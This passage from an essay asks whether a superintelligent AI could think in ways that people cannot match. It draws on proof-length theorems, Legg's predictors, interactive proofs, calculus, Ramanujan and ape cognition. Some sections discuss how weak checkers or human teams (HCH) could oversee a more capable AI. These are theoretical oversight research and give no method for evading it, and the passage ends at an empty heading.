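The definition of N is second-order because it generalizes over all inductive sets. According to Ketland's 2005 article, the full proof without abbreviations fills less than a page. Benzmüller and Kerber observe in *A Lost Proof* (2001) that replacing the fives with larger numbers barely changes the second-order proof, while the first-order proof grows without limit.

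Everyday reasoning contains milder cases. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this that doesn't mention numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. When he gave people similar examples, such as 20 people sharing 15 handouts, they called the conclusion obvious.

Boolos took his example as evidence that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognize valid arguments, so in this case humans have the advantage. The example also compares two languages rather than two minds. A student who knows only first-order logic can learn the second-order proof in an afternoon, or reach the same result by adding axioms about sets. A similar gap between AI and people would last only if the AI used a language that people could not learn, and the theorem does not imply that such a language exists.

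In this example, the hard part of finding a short proof is thinking of the right concept, and the rest is routine. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules. None could solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every inductive set. With these, a prover called E found a 45-step proof in 14 seconds, working out the intermediate results itself. When the researchers combined the definitions into one, E took less than half a second.

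### What lemmas save

These provers failed to invent the definitions because their designers built them to search without *lemmas*, which are intermediate results proved once and reused as often as necessary. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) adds that first-order lemmas would not make the first-order proof of Boolos's conclusion manageable, because the lemma it needs is about all properties.

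In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that any first-order proof can be rewritten without lemmas, though it may become much longer. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) includes a small example that resembles a row of dominoes. Each domino knocks over the next, and the task is to prove that pushing domino 0 brings down domino 2ⁿ. A direct proof uses that rule 2ⁿ times. A proof with lemmas first shows that each domino brings down the one two places further on, then uses that result twice to get four places, then eight, and so on. For n = 30, this replaces about a billion steps with 30 short lemmas.

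The logicians Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found families of theorems whose proofs lengthen far more when lemmas are not allowed. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) reports that in Statman's family, proofs with lemmas grow only polynomially, like n² or n³, from one theorem to the next, while no *elementary* function limits the growth of proofs without them. Elementary functions include 2ⁿ, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, and every tower of exponentials with a fixed number of levels. Matching the growth of the proofs without lemmas therefore takes a tower that keeps gaining levels, and soon no computer could make up the difference for a mind that never formed lemmas.

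People form lemmas all the time, so the question is whether AI forms better ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares proofs written by OpenAI's systems with those in mathlib, which was written by hundreds of people and is the main library for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The paper estimates how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused, and how much of that saving the proof already achieves. By this estimate, the AI proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and mathlib's proofs achieved 73%. Intermediate claims lengthened 40% of the AI proofs and 13% of those in mathlib.

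The comparison somewhat favors humans, because reviewers polish mathlib while OpenAI's proofs are closer to working drafts. Aryal's measure also counts repetition rather than insight, so a proof with one brilliant lemma and a lot of clutter would score badly. Still, the comparison gives no sign that AI organizes proofs better than people do.

### Limits that apply to every mind

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that a better idea would help very little. A list of n names can be in any of n! orders, and each comparison of two names has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting a billion names by comparing them therefore takes at least 28.5 billion comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 28.9 billion, so a better method could reduce that number by less than 2%.

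That limit covers only methods that compare names with each other. It doesn't apply to sorting cards into pigeonholes by their first letter, then their second, because the cards are never compared. But any method of finding all the duplicates has to read the billion names, so it can reduce the 30 billion steps by a factor of at most about 30. Similarly, someone trying to guess a random 20-digit code, told only "right" or "wrong" each time, needs 5 × 10¹⁹ guesses on average. Intelligence can help only by getting around the rules, for example by persuading the owner to reveal the code.

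However, many of the barriers that computer scientists rely on are conjectures. For example, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard for ordinary computers. In 2026, AI disproved two long-trusted conjectures, one about a problem called 3SUM and the other about shortest paths, and proved a third, VP ≠ VNP.

Undecidability is a different kind of limit. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite. So no mind that runs as a program, human or artificial, can settle every case. But one such mind could still settle many more cases than another, and there would always be room for improvement.

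The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no best program. For every program that does such a task, another does it much faster on all but finitely many inputs, and the faster program can be improved on in the same way, without end. Blum's tasks are artificial and have no practical use. At the other extreme, every position of a standard Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and no solver can use fewer moves than one that always finds the shortest solution.

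A common objection to arguments from complexity is that they usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while people mostly need good answers to ordinary ones. For example, every known method for finding the shortest route through many points can take an astronomical time in the worst case. Yet in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. When an exact answer is out of reach, an approximate one is often enough. If a delivery company's routes are already within 1% of the best possible, a superintelligence could shorten them by 1% at most.

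The objection weakens both claims that some problem will stop AI and claims of enormous gaps. Statman chose his theorems to make lemmas as useful as possible, and ordinary mathematics may contain few such theorems.

### Predictors and the ladder of minds

The theorems so far concern single tasks. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that covers all computable tasks at once:

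Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent under test and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

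With the usual way of encoding programs, the weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1 and the gap between any two agents is bounded. As with win rates, this bound comes from the scoring method. An agent that masters an additional million complex environments may score only a tiny fraction higher than one that doesn't. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language.

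Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg asked whether a short predictor with unlimited time, memory and data could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

Legg showed that it could not. For any predictor, you can produce a sequence it always gets wrong by running it and writing down the opposite of each guess. Take a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit. It gets every digit wrong on 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, even though the pattern is obvious. A program that generates such a sequence needs only the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity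 up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also proved that some predictors only slightly more complex than n can learn all these sequences.

The same argument shows that every predictor can be improved. A few added lines of code can recognize the one sequence a predictor always gets wrong and otherwise leave its guesses unchanged. The new predictor eventually learns everything the old one did plus that sequence, but there is another sequence it always gets wrong, so the process can be repeated forever. Each repetition adds only a single contrived pattern, so even endless improvements of this kind need not add anything useful.

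Legg's theorem also limits how far a program can improve itself in isolation. If a program writes its successor without outside input, the old program already serves as a description of the new one, so the new one can be only slightly more complex. A program would need outside information to move much higher on Legg's scale.

This limit may hardly matter in practice. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. Sequences that require a complex predictor are slower than that, and nobody could compute them very far. But the short predictor is far too slow to use. To guess the digit after the hundredth, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, which could total about 10⁶⁰ steps. Real minds therefore probably differ more in how quickly they find good predictions than in which patterns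 they could eventually learn.

Legg also proved that beyond a certain level of complexity, no proof can establish that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. He puts this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of axioms. People might have such a predictor and see it succeed in every test, but they could never prove how general it was.

### How a weak checker can test a stronger prover

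Individual answers are often much easier to check than a whole mind. Suppose Ana is color-blind, and Ben claims that two balls that look identical to her have different colors. Ana hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ana can be confident that the colors differ, although she still cannot see the difference.

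Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. A similar method works for long calculations. Ben claims that g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy adds up to 6 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. Ana could add four numbers herself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ cases. Instead, she asks questions:

1. Ben adds up the cases for y, leaves x open and sends 4x + 1. Ana tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 5 = 6, as claimed.
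2. Ana picks a random number for x, say 7. Ben's formula gives 29. He now sends g(7, y) as 7 + 15y. Ana tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 7 + 22 = 29.
3. Ana picks a random number for y, say 3, and Ben's new formula gives 52. She works out g(7, 3) herself and also gets 52.

If the claimed total were false, Ben would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at Ana's random number. Ben would then need a second false formula to match that wrong value, and Ana's own calculation would almost certainly show that the second formula was false. If she chooses from a million numbers each time, the chance that she accepts a false total is at most two in a million. With 100 variables, the exchange takes about 100 rounds.

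In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It includes working out which player can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker with limited time can verify by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. Because the two classes are the same, a person with a laptop could in principle verify a powerful AI's claim that the first player can force a win in one of these games, even if the laptop would take longer than the age of the universe to work that out itself.

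The person would still have no idea how to win, because the exchange consists of formulas and random numbers and doesn't have to explain a strategy. Cryptographers design *zero-knowledge* proofs, which reveal nothing except that a claim is true. People can therefore check the claims of a much stronger mind without understanding why they are true. Such checking works this well only for claims with an exact mathematical form. No known protocol lets a weak checker verify in this way that an economic policy is wise or that a new drug will be safe in thirty years.

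### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems shows how many useful ideas are still undiscovered. Algorithms for sorting by comparison can hardly be improved further, while those for factoring may be improved a great deal or not at all. Knowing that a short proof exists also doesn't help an AI or a person much in finding it.

The theorems also don't show that AI will find such ideas first. People invented merge sort, second-order logic and Boolos's proof, and others could use them as soon as someone explained them. An idea that people can learn gives its discoverer a temporary lead, though that lead may be enormous. Calculus is a historical example, and we have records of what people could do before and after it.

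## What the discovery of calculus shows

Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change, such as speed, and of the totals that build up from them, such as distance. Until the late seventeenth century, only a few of the world's best mathematicians could find the area under an unfamiliar curve. Teenagers now do it for homework, although human brains have not changed, so calculus is a good test of how much a method alone can improve what people can do.

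### One area, found two ways

Take the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1. The older approach cuts it into thin upright strips, treats each strip as a rectangle and adds them up:

1. With ten strips, each is 0.1 wide, and the heights at their right-hand edges are 0.1², 0.2² and so on up to 1². The total is 0.385, which is slightly too big because every rectangle sticks out above the curve.
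2. With n strips, the total is (1² + 2² + ... + n²) / n³.
3. The sum of the first n squares is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6.
4. The total is therefore 1/3 + 1/(2n) + 1/(6n²). As the strips get thinner, the last two terms shrink towards 0 and leave 1/3.

Step 3 is the hard step because nothing in the problem suggests the formula. One way to find it is to notice that (k + 1)³ − k³ = 3k² + 3k + 1 and add up both sides for every k from 1 to n. Nearly all the terms on the left then cancel.

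Calculus treats the area as something that grows. Moving the right-hand edge a tiny distance h past x adds a strip about x² tall and h wide, so the area grows at the rate x². The next step is to find an expression that grows at that rate. When x increases by h, x³ increases by 3x²h + 3xh² + h³. Dividing by h gives 3x² + 3xh + h², which approaches 3x² as h shrinks. So x³ grows at the rate 3x², its *derivative*, and x³/3 grows at the rate x². At x = 1 this *antiderivative* equals 1/3, the same answer as before.

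For the curve y = x⁹, the strips require a formula for the sum of the first n ninth powers:

n¹⁰/10 + n⁹/2 + 3n⁸/4 − 7n⁶/10 + n⁴/2 − 3n²/20

The trick for squares can be extended to ninth powers, but only by first working out the sums for the lower powers. The calculus solution takes one line. The derivative of xᵐ is always m times xᵐ⁻¹, so the antiderivative of x⁹ is x¹⁰/10 and the area is 1/10.

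The advantage is greater for curves that aren't simple powers. For y = x√(1 + x²), the sum of the strips has no convenient formula, but the rules of calculus give the antiderivative (1 + x²)^(3/2)/3 and an area of about 0.609. Anyone who knows the rules can find the derivative of any ordinary formula, but finding an antiderivative can take ingenuity, and sometimes no ordinary formula for it exists. In the 1830s Joseph Liouville proved that no formula built from the usual functions gives the area under the bell curve of statistics.

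### Two thousand years of preparation

In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line across it. He filled the space with triangles, each round adding a quarter as much area as the one before. He showed that 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... equals 4/3, so the whole area is 4/3 that of the first triangle. He also knew how to sum squares. Around the year 1000, Ibn al-Haytham worked out how to sum fourth powers to find a volume.

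In southern India, the Kerala school founded by Madhava around 1400 found that π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on. Its members also knew that for large n the sum of the first n pth powers is close to nᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1), which is enough to find the area under the curve y = x⁹. There is no good evidence that their work reached Europe before Newton.

European mathematicians worked on the same problems in the seventeenth century. Bonaventura Cavalieri worked through the powers one at a time, up to the ninth. Pierre de Fermat then handled them all at once, using strips whose widths shrink in a constant ratio. He also had a method for finding tangents. John Wallis extended the results to fractional powers in 1656, largely by spotting patterns. Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor as professor at Cambridge, proved a geometric version of the link between areas and tangents.

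By 1660 a well-read mathematician could have found the area under x⁹ without calculus, but nobody had a single set of rules that worked on almost any formula. Isaac Newton developed one in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed another about ten years later. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, but historians now agree that each made the discovery independently.

Newton and Leibniz found calculus within a decade of each other, after two thousand years in which nobody had, which suggests that earlier work had put it within reach. Without them, it would probably have arrived somewhat later, but not centuries later. Such coincidences are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Their list can't show how many ideas would only ever have occurred to one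 person, and it leaves out ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Symbols that do some of the thinking

Greek geometers pictured x² as a square and x³ as a cube, so x⁹ had no meaning for them, and they could hardly ask about the area under the curve y = x⁹. Modern notation for powers, which René Descartes popularized in 1637, made that question easy to ask.

Leibniz took great care over his symbols. He wrote dy/dx for the rate at which y changes as x changes. Suppose a car burns 0.08 liters of fuel per kilometer and travels at 90 kilometers per hour. It burns 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 liters per hour. With F for fuel, s for distance and t for time, Leibniz's version is:

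dF/dt = dF/ds × ds/dt

The two ds terms seem to cancel, as they would in ordinary fractions. This is the chain rule, one of the most useful rules in calculus, and someone who has forgotten it can often reconstruct it from the symbols. Newton put a dot over a quantity to mean its rate of change over time, so his notation has no obvious way to write a rate over distance, such as liters per kilometer.

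According to *Johann Bernoulli's Brachistochrone*, a history of the period, Leibniz's papers in the journal *Acta Eruditorum* drew in other mathematicians, who worked together to refine his methods and notation. Most of that notation is still in use, while little of Newton's survives except his dot notation. British mathematicians kept using the dots for over a century and fell behind the rest of Europe. The notation was probably only part of the reason, since the quarrel over who invented calculus first had also cut them off from colleagues abroad.

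Good notation partly makes up for humans' small working memory, so an AI with a larger working memory might gain less from it.

### The challenge of 1696

In June 1696 Johann Bernoulli, a Swiss follower of Leibniz, published a problem in *Acta Eruditorum*. Given two points A and B in a vertical plane, he asked readers to find the path along which a body sliding under its own weight gets from A to B in the shortest time (Knobloch, *Leibniz and the Brachistochrone*). This path is now called the brachistochrone, from the Greek for "shortest time".

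Galileo had considered the question in 1638, without calculus. He showed that a body descends faster along an arc of a circle than along a straight line, and concluded that the arc was the fastest path of all. It is not. These are the times without friction when B is one meter below A and one meter to the side:

| Path | Time |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.639 seconds |
| Arc of a circle | 0.592 seconds |
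| Cycloid, the true answer | 0.583 seconds |

A cycloid is the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. Johann Bernoulli found the quickest path by imagining the falling body as a ray of light. Light passing through layers of different materials takes the quickest route, and physicists already knew how much it bends at each boundary. Bernoulli divided the drop into thin layers, where the speed in each layer depended on how far the body had fallen. As the layers became infinitely thin, the rule for bending became an equation relating the slope of the path to its depth. Calculus was then enough to show that the path was a cycloid.

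BYU's teaching handout *Which path is fastest* reports that Johann Bernoulli apparently took two weeks to solve the brachistochrone problem and Newton less than a day. Bernoulli allowed six months for replies, and according to MacTutor's *The brachistochrone problem*, Leibniz persuaded him to extend the deadline so that foreign mathematicians would have a chance. MacTutor lists Newton, Leibniz, Bernoulli's brother Jacob and the Marquis de l'Hôpital as the other solvers. The BYU handout adds Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus.

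Everyone who solved the challenge knew calculus. Their success is only a rough measure of the gap between people with calculus and people without it, because nobody recorded how many others tried and failed, and the journal's readers included most of the people who had learned calculus from Leibniz's papers.

L'Hôpital is the most informative of the solvers because a few years' tuition took him across the gap. *The Bountiful Bernoullis of Basel* recounts that he had known nothing about calculus a few years earlier, when he paid Johann Bernoulli to teach it to him.

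The table also shows that a large advantage in finding an answer can make little difference to the result. Galileo's arc is less than 2% slower than the cycloid. Someone building a slide would have lost almost nothing by taking his advice, even though Galileo could not have found the best curve without the new method.

The brachistochrone problem later became routine. The solvers had used different approaches, each designed for this problem. In the 1740s and 1750s, Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed a general equation for finding the best curve of almost any kind. Physics students now use it to solve Bernoulli's problem in about a page.

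### From a six-page paper to the classroom

Newton showed his early work to only a few people. Leibniz published first, in 1684, but his six-page paper was so condensed that even the Bernoulli brothers had to study it at length. L'Hôpital published the first textbook on differential calculus in 1696, based largely on Johann Bernoulli's lessons. Within about thirty years of Newton's discovery, a reader could learn the subject from a book.

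Learning the rules of calculus was easier than explaining why they worked. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the reasoning behind derivatives. To find the derivative of x², mathematicians let x grow by h, divided the increase by h to get 2x + h, and then dropped the h to get 2x. Berkeley pointed out that if h is zero, they couldn't validly divide by it, and if it isn't zero, they couldn't validly drop it. He mocked these vanishing increments as "ghosts of departed quantities".

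He was right, and mathematicians had no satisfactory answer until the nineteenth century, when Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass made the idea of a limit precise. Their definition never sets h to zero. The derivative is 2x because, for any margin of error, 2x + h is within that margin of 2x whenever h is close enough to zero but not equal to it.

Mathematicians used calculus for about 150 years before they could fully justify it. In the meantime they had good reason to trust the results, because they could check many of them against simpler methods or observations. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used calculus to predict when Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun, and they were off by about a month in an orbit of 76 years. An AI might similarly give people a method that they could use and test long before they understood it.

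About 400,000 American high school students now take an Advanced Placement exam in calculus each year. Many can apply the rules but can't answer Berkeley's objections, because students usually learn the full justification in a university course. Learning to use calculus is much easier than learning why it works, and both are far easier than inventing it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought that much of human progress happens in stages. One clever person works out how to do something once, another breaks it into steps that ordinary people can follow, and, more recently, a third turns the steps into software. Calculus has been through all three stages, and a free program can now find antiderivatives that would take a good student an hour.

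### How far the comparison with AI goes

Another commenter in the same discussion listed calculus among history's gains in the quality of intelligence, along with the number zero, set theory and Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. By the definition used here, calculus gave the people who knew it a qualitative advantage, because extra time could not make up for lacking it. In the two thousand years after Archimedes, mathematicians failed to find areas that a student can now find in an afternoon.

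The advantage did not last, though. Newton had calculus to himself for about ten years, and others could learn it as soon as someone was willing to explain it. If AI's discoveries are like calculus, people will often be behind but will keep catching up, and the size of the gap will depend on how fast discoveries arrive compared with how fast people can learn them. People would have time to write textbooks if a discovery came every thirty years, but not if a hundred came every month.

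AI's discoveries might be harder to learn than calculus was, for two reasons. First, Leibniz chose symbols that suited his own human mind, so it is not surprising that they suited other people too. An AI's methods need only suit the AI, unless its developers train it to explain them. Second, calculus is famous partly because people could learn it. An idea that only its inventor could use would probably have been lost when the inventor died. The history of successful ideas may therefore make human thought look more teachable than it is, and a fair test would also include ideas that failed to spread.

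### Ramanujan's formulas

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the best-known example of someone whose results spread without his way of finding them. In January 1913 he wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. He was then a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, earning £20 a year, and had no degree. Discover's *A Century On, This Math Prodigy's Formulas Are Finally Unravelled* says the equations in the letter came without proofs, and that some of Hardy's colleagues thought the writer was a charlatan.

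Many of Ramanujan's formulas are easy to test but very hard to think of. For example, 1/(2π√2) is very nearly 1103/99², a formula Hardy quotes in his obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (1921). Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both are 0.11253954 to eight decimal places, but this check doesn't explain where 1103 came from. The fraction is the start of an infinite series for 1/π. The programmer Bill Gosper used that series to compute 17 million digits of π in 1985, two years before Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a proof of the series. Wolfram (2016), in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, notes that software can now check the formulas in Ramanujan's letter to Hardy numerically, and that for some of them it produces the answer directly.

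Correct ideas can also look absurd. Ramanujan told Hardy that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ... equals −1/12, and added that Hardy would probably direct him to the lunatic asylum. Adding the terms one by one gives a total that grows without limit, but a standard method of extending formulas beyond their usual range assigns the series the value −1/12.

Ramanujan was wrong in other claims, including one about how many numbers up to a given limit are squares or sums of two squares, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The main part of his formula was right, and Edmund Landau had proved it in 1908, but Ramanujan believed that his version was far more accurate than it is. Hardy reports that many of Ramanujan's results on prime numbers were also false. His successes with series were therefore a poor guide to his reliability on primes. People face a similar risk if they trust an AI on a new subject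 because it has been right about everything they could check.

Hardy wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and generalizing from examples, and was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of how he did so. After Hardy taught him some modern mathematics, Ramanujan knew whether he had proved something, but nobody managed to teach his way of working to anyone else.

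Mathematicians did catch up with the results. Bruce Berndt has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge. Ramanujan filled them in about ten years, and Berndt's project took about twenty, with help from earlier proofs and later theory. Proving the theorems therefore took only about twice as long as finding them, but others might have needed far longer to find them.

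### How unusual was his thinking?

Hardy could not be sure, but he believed that all mathematicians, including Ramanujan, think in fundamentally the same way. Ramanujan multiplied large numbers by the ordinary method, and when he and Percy MacMahon independently calculated a table of partitions, MacMahon was slightly faster and more accurate.

A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The numbers 9, 14 and 19 have 30, 135 and 490 partitions. Ramanujan noticed that each of these counts is a multiple of 5, and that the pattern continues at every fifth number. According to Hardy, Ramanujan found all his results of this kind by studying numerical examples. Noticing the pattern took talent, but other people can see how he did it.

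The same is true of the most famous story about Ramanujan. Hardy visited him in a nursing home and mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). A reply to the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* cites Berndt's view that this was not a sudden insight, because Ramanujan had recorded the fact in a notebook years earlier. Hardy then asked about fourth powers, and Ramanujan could not think of an example. Euler had found one, 635,318,657, in the eighteenth century.

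The reply also explains a puzzle that Ramanujan solved as soon as he heard it. A street has n houses, numbered from 1 upwards. For one of them, house x, the house numbers on one side add up to the same total as those on the other. The task is to find both numbers, given that the street has more than 50 houses and fewer than 500. Ramanujan gave a single expression that covers every such street. The reasoning can be reconstructed:

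1. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
2. This is an example of Pell's equation, a² − 2b² = 1, which mathematicians have studied for centuries.
3. Its solutions come from the *continued fraction* 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...))). Stopping at every second stage gives 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408.
4. In each fraction, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. The last one gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

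The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute, and continued fractions were one of Ramanujan's specialties. This makes the speed of his answer much less mysterious. It does less to explain the formulas for π, because even experts who know the proof may wonder how anyone thought to look for them.

### Could many ordinary thinkers match him?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a general version of this question in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out every kind of reasoning, or whether some effective kinds are fundamentally beyond human understanding. The answer matters for proposals to have teams of people, or AI systems imitating them, supervise more capable AI.

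His idealized team is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. If each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions, ten levels of people do 1.1 billion days of thinking, or about three million years. But no one person thinks for more than a day, which is too short to learn calculus.

Christiano wanted such a team to *epistemically dominate* any AI it supervised. Roughly, someone who knew the beliefs of both would always adopt the team's. If the team put the chance of rain at 70% and the AI put it at 40%, a person who knew both figures would also put it at 70%. The team would need to know everything useful that the AI knew, including things the AI never said.

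He explains how this could work when an AI reasons in explicit steps. Suppose it plays poker well because it assumes that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. The team can check whether that assumption fits past games and, if it does, adopt it and follow the AI's deductions from there.

Later that year, Alex Zhu asked in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* about an AI that proved theorems in Ramanujan's style. He accepted that people could verify its results step by step, as mathematicians had done with most of Ramanujan's. But he saw no reason to think that breaking reasoning into explicit steps would reproduce the intuition behind those results.

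One respondent suggested that the team would have to work out how the AI functioned and then reason in the same way, which could take an extremely large number of steps. Christiano had assumed that a team would need only a fixed multiple of the number of steps the AI used. If the multiple were 10, an AI that used a million steps would require a team with ten million. If the requirement grew with the square of the AI's steps instead, the team would need a trillion. The respondent argued that even this might not be enough, because the team might first have to develop new theories, such as an account of how confident to be in unproved mathematical claims.

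The commenter who explained the street puzzle was more optimistic, arguing that a system that can imitate today's best mathematicians should also be able to imitate Ramanujan, since his thinking was not wholly different from theirs. The commenter may be right, but was assuming that the tree contains outstanding mathematicians, whereas Zhu doubted whether explicit reasoning can replace such mathematicians' intuition.

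Calculus suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the right question. A tree of people who had never heard of calculus could easily divide the work of adding up the areas of a million strips under the curve y = x². To do better, someone in the tree would have to ask instead which expression grows at the rate x². The work after that is easy to divide, but no rule for dividing the original problem leads to that question. Someone in a big enough tree might ask it by chance, among an enormous number of useless questions.

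Another commenter suggested that the team settle for less and reject any reasoning it cannot understand within its budget. A team that applied this rule to Ramanujan's letters in 1913 might have avoided his false claims about primes, but it would probably have rejected many of his correct formulas too.

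## Apes and humans as evidence about gaps in kind

Calculus separated people who all had the same kind of brain, and lessons closed the gap. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is much wider, and lessons do not close it. Chimpanzees can learn to put the numerals 1 to 9 in order, but nobody has taught one long division. This is the clearest known case of a qualitative advantage, and writers on AI often use it as a model:

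1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, which is recent by evolution's standards.
2. Their brains still have the same kinds of cells in much the same layout. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Estimates for chimpanzees are about 28 billion and 7 billion.
3. This modest difference had vast effects, including language, science and control of the planet.
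4. So another modest improvement, this time in a machine, might leave people where chimpanzees are now.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about how suddenly AI might advance, describes this history as the usual evidence for expecting a leap.

The neuron counts can't support step 4 by themselves. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it triples about six times in three years. AI has improved a great deal in the past three years, but not by six steps as big as the one from chimpanzees to humans. Neuron counts are also an unreliable guide to which animals are more intelligent. By one count, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. So the analogy depends on what else changed in humans and whether it could change again.

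### Brains or inherited knowledge

Bostrom attributes most of the human advantage over other apes to better brains. *Superintelligence 5* cites his point that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have impressive skills without belonging to a civilization of millions. Katja Grace, who hosted the reading group, doubted that this shows much, because even an isolated band has learned from many earlier generations through language, as Bostrom admits in a footnote. She argued that such bands might be just as capable as they are even if humans were unusual only in how well they collect knowledge from one another.

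Clever adults without the local knowledge would be a better test, and there are historical cases. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills starved in inland Australia, on land where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate it too, but apparently skipped steps that make it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the story to argue that human brains achieve little without inherited knowledge. But King could live among the Yandruwandha and learn from them in a way no chimpanzee could, so the brain matters as well.

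Grace asked whether tests on chimpanzees might provide better evidence.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led on everything. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, they should have led mainly on the social tasks. These are the average scores, with some of the individual tasks:

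| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Following a reward when containers swap places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
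| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The totals fit the idea of a special talent for learning from others, but a third of the social score comes from a single task with three trials, copying a solution. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20.

The tie on physical tasks is also less exact than it looks. Participants could score points by guessing on 90% of those tasks, which brings the averages closer together. The children did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human specialty may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average and had far more experience than the toddlers, so equal scores don't mean that the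 two species have equal potential.

Later studies suggest the tests may be too coarse to separate species well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains have only about 2 billion neurons.

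### The chimpanzee who beat the students

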